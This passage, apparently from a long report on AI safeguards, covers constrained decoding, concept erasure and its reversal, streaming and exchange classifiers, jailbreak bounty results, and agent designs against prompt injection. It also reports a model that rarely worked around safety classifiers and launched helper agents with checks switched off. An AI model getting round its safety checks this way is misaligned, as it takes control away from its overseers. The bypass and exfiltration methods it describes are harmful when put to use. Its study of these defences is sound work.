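Without the mask, the model would have written "refund approved" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "needs review" with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Choosing between the two permitted outputs in those proportions would give "needs review" about 86% of the time. The rule was meant to protect customers, but it has caused the shop to approve refunds that the model would usually have denied. Correcting this exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all the possible endings, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for the whole output. For labels as short as the shop's, it is easier to make each one a single token.

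### Small sets protect best

Constrained decoding is most useful for safety when it leaves the model very few options. If a shop's model can only output one of three labels, no prompt can make it output instructions for a weapon or another customer's address, and the shop doesn't have to recognise the attack. Allow-list validation protects SQL queries in much the same way.

*Decode-Time Grammars* measures how much freedom a mask leaves by summing, over all steps, the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens. One choice among three labels comes to about 1.6 bits. If the shop adds a free-text field of 100 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000, that field alone comes to about 1,660 bits, so the output can fit the shop's data format and still contain a paragraph of dangerous instructions.

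A mask limits the outcomes an injection can produce, but it can't stop the attacker from influencing which one occurs, and even a choice of 1.6 bits can matter. If a mask limited the recruiter's model to valid scores, the score wanted by the candidate with the hidden text would still be among them. The shop's dishonest seller could likewise try to get complaints about his kettle sorted under *delivery*.

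For tool calls, the shop can build the permitted set from facts outside the conversation. When the assistant fills in an order number for a cancellation, the software could allow only the numbers of that customer's open orders. This would prevent the assistant from cancelling another customer's order, though it might still choose the wrong one of this customer's orders.

Someone will often notice when a mask fails. If an answer is cut off by its length limit, or the mask never ran, the next program will probably be unable to read the output and will report an error. The operator can repair a grammar without retraining the model. A label that is valid but wrong causes no error, so the shop still needs a way to check important decisions.

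### Taking a concept out of an image generator

Nobody can list every acceptable picture the way a shop can list three labels for complaints. Most of the image generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. To keep out nudity, a celebrity's face or a company's logo, a developer can steer each step away from the unwanted concept without changing the model's weights. The developer can also change the weights so that the model no longer produces the concept, which researchers call concept erasure. According to *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), concept erasure is appealing because retraining a model from scratch whenever someone finds a problem in its data would cost far too much.

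One study tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, using versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. With one method, MACE, ordinary objects were missing from 98.6% of images when the prompt named them, but from only 70.5% when a long description replaced the name. The erasure still had some effect, since the original model left the object out of only 23.2% of images for the same descriptions. MACE made little difference for unsafe content, where 65.5% of images were clean with it and 60.6% without it.

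A likely reason is that many methods mostly cut the link between a word and a picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) reaches this conclusion after testing inputs other than ordinary text. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) criticises earlier tests for trying only the erased word. A test of whether "vehicle" has been erased should also try "car" and "red car".

Erasing a concept also makes the model worse for honest users. In Wei and colleagues' tests, models with bicycles erased often struggled to draw motorbikes, and generating an image took roughly two to eight times as long. However, repairing the erasure is quicker than repairing a language model's refusals. Removing one more concept took between 30 seconds and a little over an hour, depending on the method.

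### Does the removal last?

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from models, then gave the models ordinary further training on other images of the same general kind. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained the model on other random celebrities. They didn't choose the new images to restore the erased concepts. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased content before and after this training, for four of their seven methods.

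| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

EraseDiff removed the objects almost completely, but nearly all of them later came back, so a test on the day of release can be misleading. UCE was the most stable, but its rate of unsafe content stayed at 65%, so there was little removal to undo. Erased content sometimes returned even when the prompt didn't mention it. After cars were erased from one model, it put a car in the picture when prompted for an aeroplane.

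Deliberate attempts to reverse erasure go further than unrelated training. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) reports that light retraining brought erased objects back in high quality after both ESD and UCE, even though UCE had resisted unrelated training. However, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found a fourfold difference in robustness between two versions of ESD that change different parts of the model.

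Retraining might teach the model the concept again, so it would not prove that the concept had been there before. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, therefore kept the weights and prompts unchanged. They added signals taken from the original model to the erased model's internal states, and compared the results with those from random signals of the same size. Bicycles came back in 81% to 100% of images across the five methods they could test, and nudity in 48% to 77%. Monet's style never came back, and most of the copyrighted characters and logos rarely did.

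This is good evidence that the erased models could still draw the objects when given the right internal signal, but it doesn't fully settle whether the concept had survived. The signal came from the original model, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may have supplied some of what the erasure removed. And some of the images their detector counted contained only a texture or a part of the object.

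An operator who relies on erasure therefore needs to test it again after every update, using prompts that describe the erased concept as well as prompts that name it, because the model has no built-in signal that a concept has come back.

### When users hold the weights

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run and modify them. A decoding mask or steering step is part of the software around the model, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. Refusal training and concept erasure change the weights, so they still constrain anyone who uses the published weights without modifying them.

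These constraints offer much less protection against someone who changes the model, and none can be relied on to stop a determined person who has the weights. Two of the models that Wu and colleagues used to test prompt filters had been altered to suppress refusals. Light retraining also restored concepts that had been erased from image generators. A user could even undo an erasure unintentionally by training the model on pictures of something else.

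The shop's position is different if it downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers. Its customers can send messages but can't change the weights or the decoding software, so a mask limits them just as it would with a closed model. But the shop has to supply more of the protection itself. François and colleagues note that most closed models offered over the internet come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters, which downloaded weights don't include.

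## What is gained by checking the answer?

An output classifier scores what the model has written, so it doesn't have to predict how the model will respond. If a customer asks the shop's assistant for help with a weapon and the model refuses, the classifier can let the refusal through. If a harmless question about a kettle produces dangerous advice, the classifier might block it. Developers train output classifiers much as they train input classifiers, and the operator again chooses a threshold.

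A classifier can't always judge an answer without seeing the question. Suppose one customer asks whether she can return a kettle without its box, and another asks whether he can keep using a kettle with a cracked base. If the assistant tells both, "Yes, that's fine," a classifier that reads only the answers has to give them the same score, even though they mean different things. An exchange classifier also reads the questions, so it can tell the two replies apart.

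Some harm isn't visible even in the whole exchange, and Ball and colleagues' theorem on answers covers this case. A more everyday difficulty is that the user may start reading the answer before the model has finished writing it.

### Checking an answer that is still being written

Chat services usually stream their answers, and a classifier trained on complete answers is poorly suited to streaming. According to *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), the operator can either hold back the whole answer until the check finishes or show the words as they are generated and risk users seeing harmful text first.

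Suppose the shop's model writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 500 tokens. If the shop checks the whole answer before showing it, the customer looks at an empty box for ten seconds. If it shows the words immediately, the software can withdraw them when the check flags them, but a user who was trying to extract something may already have copied them. The user can also guess fairly well from the timing of the withdrawal which words triggered the check.

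The shop could instead release the answer in batches of 25 tokens, checking each batch first. The delay is then about half a second plus the time for the check, and nobody sees unchecked text. But the classifier has to judge an answer that stops in the middle of a sentence.

One approach is to train the classifier to find the earliest point at which an answer has become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues train theirs, StreamGuard, to forecast where the answer is going. For each partial answer in the training data, four language models write four continuations each, and another model scores the 16 completed answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The training target is the average:

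*target = (sum of the 16 harm scores) / 16*

Suppose a reply about cleaning products begins, "Two of these react with each other." It could continue with a warning to keep them apart or with instructions for misusing them. If four of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the training target is 0.25. A classifier that checks only for harm in the text so far would label this beginning safe. Once trained, StreamGuard produces its forecast directly, so the live service doesn't need to generate continuations.

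Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing of flags on 813 unsafe answers. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the sentence where the harm began. Both classifiers in the table have 8 billion parameters.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for harm already present | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, which forecasts | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

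StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64. Both rarely flagged an answer late, so their failures are mostly harmful answers they never flag. However, a flag could count as "on time" even if a user had already read most of a harmful sentence.

Forecasting also brings back a weakness of prompt filters, because the classifier again has to guess what the model will write. In the cleaning-products example, 12 of the 16 continuations were harmless, so a service that stopped every answer with a forecast of 0.25 would mostly cut off safety warnings. In these tests, however, forecasting didn't increase over-blocking. On a set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%. Both rates would be too high for a busy service if its ordinary traffic were as difficult as that set. The tests also didn't include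 attacks adapted to the classifiers.

### Anthropic's two classifiers of 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested answer checks against people trying to defeat them. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues at the company put one classifier on the prompt and another on the answer as it streamed. They called these Constitutional Classifiers because the training data came from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and restricted content. Claude models wrote examples of both kinds, and the developers varied their style and language. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* describes an early version of the training set with about 70,000 prompts, of which half were requests for information about biological weapons and half were harmless.

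Sharma and colleagues invited people to look for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of a set of forbidden questions. Language models graded the attempts by listing the important details in an unprotected model's answer to each question, then counting how many of those details the attacker had obtained. This is a sensible measure for questions about weapons, where a vague or partly wrong answer may be of little use.

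Over thousands of hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for an early version of Anthropic's system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which would be 3,800 refusals a day for a service with a million daily requests. According to the paper, the added computation and refusals limited how widely Anthropic could use the system.

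### Putting the question and the answer together

In the same paper, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that each of the two classifiers missed harm that could be recognized only by also reading the text the other one checked. Getting past both also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one successful attack and to 49% with another. But the large difference between these two results suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced accuracy less.

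Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the model writes anything, then scores each new batch of tokens together with everything that came before. The software saves its work on the earlier text so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. The researchers used the classifier they had built for prompts and gave it the answers too, rather than training a special model.

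They then compared it with their rebuilt version of the 2025 system. Testers attacked each system through the programming interface, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

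Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the testers who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The rate per query fell by more than half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, testers would have found about 4.2 vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. If discoveries happened independently and at random, the chance of finding two or fewer would be

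*e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21*

A system no better than the old one would do this well about one time in five. Discoveries probably aren't independent, because a tester who finds one weakness will look for others like it, which makes the counts even less reliable.

The older classifiers also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because in the 2025 work the classifiers largely determined how well the whole system resisted attack. The size of the classifiers may matter more. The old answer classifier was a smaller model than its replacement, so some of the improvement could come from using a larger model to check answers rather than from also showing it the prompt.

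The new classifier refused 0.038% of real traffic, while the rebuilt older system refused 0.073%, so the new one wasn't safer just because it refused more. There was already good reason to expect an exchange classifier to work better, because it gets information that neither of the old classifiers had. The test results mildly support that expectation.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive check

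The larger model that now checked every answer made the system about 50% more expensive to run than the older pair. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, most of that money went on conversations that needed no close attention. A cascade reduces the waste. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better, more expensive one. If the first classifier passes on a share *f* of the traffic, then

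*cost per exchange = cost of the first check + f × cost of the second check*

In Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second check uses 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of it. The full system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that reduction came from the newer version of the second classifier, which used three times less compute by itself.

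The first check can be oversensitive. Refusing 10% of customers would ruin the service, but taking a closer look at 10% of exchanges hardly affects customers. OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first check only identifies the topic, such as whether an exchange is about biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

The danger is that an exchange the first check passes never reaches the second. In earlier work, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could slightly outperform its stronger classifier on a fixed set of examples, because the weaker one removed some false alarms. They cautioned that this advantage might not hold against attackers, who could concentrate on whichever check was easier to fool.

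Testers of the cascade found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. Each took an average of 33 hours to find. No tester found one attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

A footnote adds that although bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for this version of the cascade, experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's results therefore depend on its participants' abilities and how much time they choose to spend.

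### Activation probes

Even a small separate classifier has to process all the text again, although the main model has already done so in order to write its answer. An activation probe reuses that work. For every token, the main model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results together, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

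*score = squeeze(sum of (weight × activation) + constant)*

Training finds weights that give harmful exchanges high scores and harmless ones low scores. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, for example, that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

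A score for each token is a noisy thing, and a single odd word can push it up. The probe therefore works with an average over recent tokens. One method that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used was

*new average = ½ × latest score + ½ × previous average*

Suppose the average starts at 0 and the service stops an answer when the average reaches 0.6. One token with a score of 0.9 raises the average only to 0.45, and it falls again if the next tokens look harmless. Two such tokens in a row raise it to 0.675, so the service stops the answer.

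The training labels cause another problem because they apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may begin with the same harmless sentence, after which one becomes dangerous and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 for that sentence, since half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead make training concentrate on the tokens that look most harmful. If *z* is the averaged total before the probe squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, then

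*weight of a token in training = e^z / (sum of e^z over all tokens in the exchange)*

A token with *z* = 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of a token with *z* = −4. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score without being penalised. But if it confidently flags a token in a harmless exchange, that token gets a large weight and the penalty is severe. This weighting suits a streaming service, where one mistaken flag cuts off the rest of the answer.

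Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, and only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's first classifier and almost as well as its second, with almost no extra computation, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining it with the second classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two ordinary classifiers, whose scores tended to rise and fall together. How much protection operators gain from using different checks depends on how their failures combine.

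The old attacks weren't aimed at the probe, so the 1.4% could be too optimistic. A shop that rents its model would also have to rely on the provider to run a probe.

### The system Anthropic tested for production

The final version uses a probe as the first check on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the software combines their scores, both taken before the conversion to a 0–1 range:

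*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The probe still counts for more than half of the final score, so its result affects the decision even after the second classifier takes over. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial that recorded what it would have refused. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all requests.

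Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. The table compares all four systems, with the computation used by the rebuilt 2025 system set at 100.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
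| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. If the rebuilt 2025 system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model, as the original did, the final one would add less than 1%. An operator would then have little reason to switch the check off when the service is busy.

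The evidence that it is also harder to beat is weaker. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found about 1.8 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They found one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Between campaigns, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on everything. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but Cunningham and colleagues report no results for it from the kind of experts who beat the earlier cascade.

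The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which probably overstates the improvement. The paper's own rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the final one.

Still, 0.05% is far below the 9.11% of harmless prompts that PolyGuard wrongly flagged in Wu and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably arises because Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with a few kinds of weapon, a subject ordinary users rarely raise, while Wu and colleagues tested filters on many kinds of harm. The low rate also doesn't show that most flags are correct. If only ten requests in a million were dangerous, at least 490 of the 500 flags per million would be false alarms.

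A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that ordinary bugs could work as jailbreaks, and they advise testing the whole system, not only the classifier.

### One model sold as two products

A check outside the model's weights lets a company offer different customers different limits without training a second model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

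Anthropic adjusted the limits several times in 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls in over 99% of cases. This is a good result against one known technique, but it gives little idea of how well the classifier would block a new one. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company loosened a different limit in August to reduce false positives, cutting by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve good or harmful ends.

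Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September release, says the model's classifiers still block some harmless or borderline requests. The company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. The classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

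paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a software blog, puts a number on the cost. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Since the two have identical weights, the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well.

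The safeguards can hand a task to another model instead of refusing it. paddo describes how this confused users in July, when people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent until outside testers found that a classifier was passing its hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. For an honest user, a weaker answer is usually better than none, but she can't easily correct a false positive she doesn't know about.

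Sending suspicious requests to a fallback model does seem to limit what an attacker gains. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The attackers got a forbidden answer, but not from the model the safeguards were mainly meant to protect. The fallback model still needs adequate protection of its own, because it receives the most suspicious requests.

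Sometimes the model itself gets around a check. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with those checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

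## What if the output is displayed, executed or sent?

A classifier judges what an answer means, but the browser, database or email program that receives the answer may treat part of the text as a command. Like a surname typed into a web form, the model's output is text that a stranger may have influenced.

OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications includes *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which covers software that passes on a model's output without properly validating or sanitising it. Whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, so OWASP compares this flaw to giving users indirect access to extra functions. Most of its examples are long-known web flaws in which the text now comes from a model, such as a browser running JavaScript from a model's answer.

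The remedies are also old, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. OWASP tells developers to treat the model as they would any other user, encode its output for the place where it will appear, and use parameterised queries when that output goes to a database.

Chat answers complicate the encoding because models often format them in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, which the shop's software turns into HTML. As with sellers' formatted product descriptions, the shop therefore needs a sanitiser, or a display that supports only a few safe elements. A sanitiser that looks only for scripts would let through outside images, which are a particular risk because a browser fetches them without waiting for a click, and the request can carry private data to whoever runs the address.

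Displaying output safely is difficult even for the largest companies. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview that could send a user's chat data to an outsider, even with a protective setting on. OpenAI has since patched the flaw.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that improper output handling ranks last among the ten risks in OWASP's 2026 list. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its job requires, rose from sixth to third, according to the security company Invicti. The two risks are closely related because the damage from a badly handled output depends on what the receiving program has permission to do.

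### One search term and three limits

David C suggests working out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant whether she bought a kettle last year. The model proposes a search term, "kettle", and the shop's software supplies it as the missing value in a query:

```
SELECT order_date, product FROM orders WHERE product LIKE ?
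```

The query runs under a database account that can read records but not change them. The database also limits the account to the logged-in customer's rows, and it gets the customer's identity from the login system, not from the model. The software then displays the results itself.

If an attacker controlled every word the model writes, he could still only choose a bad search term. The customer might see the wrong orders or none. She might also see all of them, because LIKE accepts a symbol that matches any text. The table shows how the worst outcome changes as the shop removes the limits.

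| Query parameter | Read-only account | Her rows only | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | She gets wrong or missing results from her own orders |
| yes | no | yes | The same |
| yes | either | no | The page shows matching orders from every customer |
| no | yes | yes | The page shows any of her data that the account can read, including fields the shop meant to hide |
| no | no | yes | The attacker changes or deletes her records |
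| no | yes | no | The page shows every customer's records |
| no | no | no | The attacker reads, changes or deletes every customer's records |

The read-only account makes no difference while the parameter is in place, because the fixed command can only read. It becomes important if a developer later inserts the model's text directly into the command. The row limit matters even without an attack. If the shop removed it, a customer who searched for "kettle" would see everyone else's kettle orders.

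The fourth and fifth rows assume that a query can't change which customer's rows the database shows. Some applications store the customer's identity in a setting that the same database connection can alter. An attacker who can write whole commands might then change the setting, so losing the parameter would also remove the row limit.

If the page also repeats the search term, for instance after "No results for", the software has to encode it for HTML as well.

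OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* applies least privilege in the same way, limiting an assistant that recommends products to read access to the product table. OWASP also warns against tools that act for one user but connect through a privileged account with access to everyone's files.

Some assistants have to write the whole query. A manager might ask how kettle sales compare with toaster sales, and no developer could prepare a command for every such question. The shop then starts in the lower half of the table and depends on the account's permissions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant of this kind that also writes Python code to analyse the results. They suggest having the code process the data without showing it to the model, so that text planted in the database can't influence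 the model. The code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer use the results to decide whether it needs another query.

### Checking each action

Suppose the assistant cancels two orders when the customer wanted to cancel only one, and an output filter then blocks its final message, "I have cancelled both orders." A check on the final answer comes too late to prevent the mistake, and in this case it also keeps the customer from finding out that both orders were cancelled.

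The shop therefore needs a check before each action takes effect. OWASP recommends putting this check in the system that carries out the action, instead of letting the model decide what it may do. The shop's order system could refuse a cancellation unless the order belongs to the logged-in customer and hasn't shipped. It could also limit how many orders the assistant can cancel in an hour, which wouldn't prevent the first mistake but would give staff time to notice a series of them.

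The system can also ask the customer to approve each action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. Even a careful customer may miss private data that an attacker has used invisible characters to hide in an email.

Checking actions separately can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can only find and move files. A planted instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, even though each ability seems harmless by itself. In the shop, looking up an order and sending a message are both routine, but together they can leak a customer's address.

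### Whose privileges should the model have?

David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the shop's assistant has processed the dishonest seller's product page, it should no longer be able to look up or cancel the customer's orders, because the seller can't do either.

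The rule doesn't directly cover a conversation that contains text from several people. A cautious extension would allow only the actions that all of them may take:

*allowed actions = (actions open to the customer) ∩ (actions open to the seller)*

The customer may cancel her own orders, the seller may edit his own page, and both may view public pages. The assistant may therefore still view public pages, but do nothing else. This is safe but inconvenient, because a customer could reasonably ask the assistant to read the product page and cancel her order if the kettle has no automatic switch-off.

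Removing tools isn't always enough, either. If the order record was already in the conversation when the seller's page arrived, the model could still put the customer's address into a link in its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, and the model's output must not create risks further along, such as a link that leaks data.

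### Planning before the untrusted text arrives

An assistant can keep more of its abilities if it chooses its actions before it processes any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, most of which use a version of this idea.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
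| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it receives outside text | Change what goes into an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools processes outside text, and the model with tools handles the results only by name | Falsify a result |
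| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and separate models without tools | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes the reply | Influence the steps before the removal |

The last design defends against attacks by the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search and deletes the customer's message before the model writes the quote.

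They also apply the action selector to a furniture shop's chatbot. The software compares each message with a list of requests that an honest customer might make and carries out the closest match if it is close enough. A manipulated message might trigger the wrong request, but presumably every request on the list is safe. The chatbot will turn away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee.

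The code-then-execute design comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, a team from Google and ETH Zurich, who published a system called CaMeL in 2025. Suppose a customer asks the assistant to email her the return period for a kettle. The model could write this program before it has processed the product page:

```
page = fetch_page("kettle")
days = reader("How many days does a buyer have to return this?", page)
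send_email(customer_address, days)
```

Here *reader* is a second model with no tools. The seller can use the page to make it return a false number, but can't change the recipient or add a fourth line. If the software accepts only a whole number from *reader*, the seller can't put a message in the email either.

CaMeL can also control where data goes by checking a policy before it uses a tool. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) reports that turning on these checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on a set of banking tasks from AgentDojo. Garby's own system tracks the source of every value and always enforces its rules. It was about as useful as CaMeL with the checks off, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

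If Garby's result holds more widely, strong enforcement doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness. But the comparison comes from the developer of a competing system and covers only one kind of work. Banking suits these designs because the user can often specify the payment in advance. The customer who wants to cancel only if the kettle lacks an automatic switch-off would need a program that includes that condition, and false information on the seller's page could still lead to the wrong decision.

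Planted text can also take effect in a later request. The shop's assistant might save a summary of the seller's page today and use it tomorrow as if it were the shop's own note, much as PHP programs fetched a stored surname and treated it as safe. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by keeping labels on saved results that show how far the system may trust and share them. The planning model can refer to a saved result without receiving its contents, and the software can check the complete plan before any tool runs.

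### Two systems in use in 2026

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets AI agents do chores such as correcting documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the system's designers assume an agent will try to do things it shouldn't. The agent can read a project but can't change it directly, and it has no passwords or access keys. The software puts any change the agent proposes in a queue.

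After the agent has finished, ordinary software checks the queue. It rejects kinds of change that the project's owner hasn't allowed and limits the number of changes, for example to three proposed code changes per run. It also removes secrets and can remove web addresses. A separate job with limited permissions then applies the remaining changes. A check at the end is early enough because none of the changes has taken effect yet. The shop could queue cancellations in the same way, though this wouldn't suit an agent that needs the result of one change before it can choose the next.

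OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which the HTML preview flaw bypassed, restricts ChatGPT's connections to outside systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so an attacker can't use a planted instruction to make it send out data through live browsing. OpenAI also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, and ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers. These are substantial restrictions, and OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

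These limits are fixed in software, so they work even if ChatGPT doesn't recognise an attack. However, they cover only certain connections, and the preview gave data another way out. OpenAI's help page for the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, acknowledges that data could still leak through connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques.

### When the answer itself is harmful

Like the web's repairs, these measures limit what text can do but don't check what it means. They wouldn't stop the shop's assistant from giving a user instructions for a weapon, and the program above would still send the seller's false return period to the right customer. Lockdown Mode has this limit too. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

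Sometimes the output harms the company itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes a picture of it.

A person may also do something that the software wouldn't let the model do. OWASP warns that models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, which can lead developers to download malware. A programmer who follows such advice installs the package on her own computer, with her own permissions. The company that runs the assistant can't restrict what she does there, so it has to catch the bad advice in the answer.

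## What changes when the same filter is moved from the prompt to the answer?

When Anthropic switched to an exchange classifier, it also changed the size of the model that checked answers, so its tests couldn't isolate the effect of position. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Goodfire, used one filter with one threshold and changed only where it ran.

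### One filter in three positions

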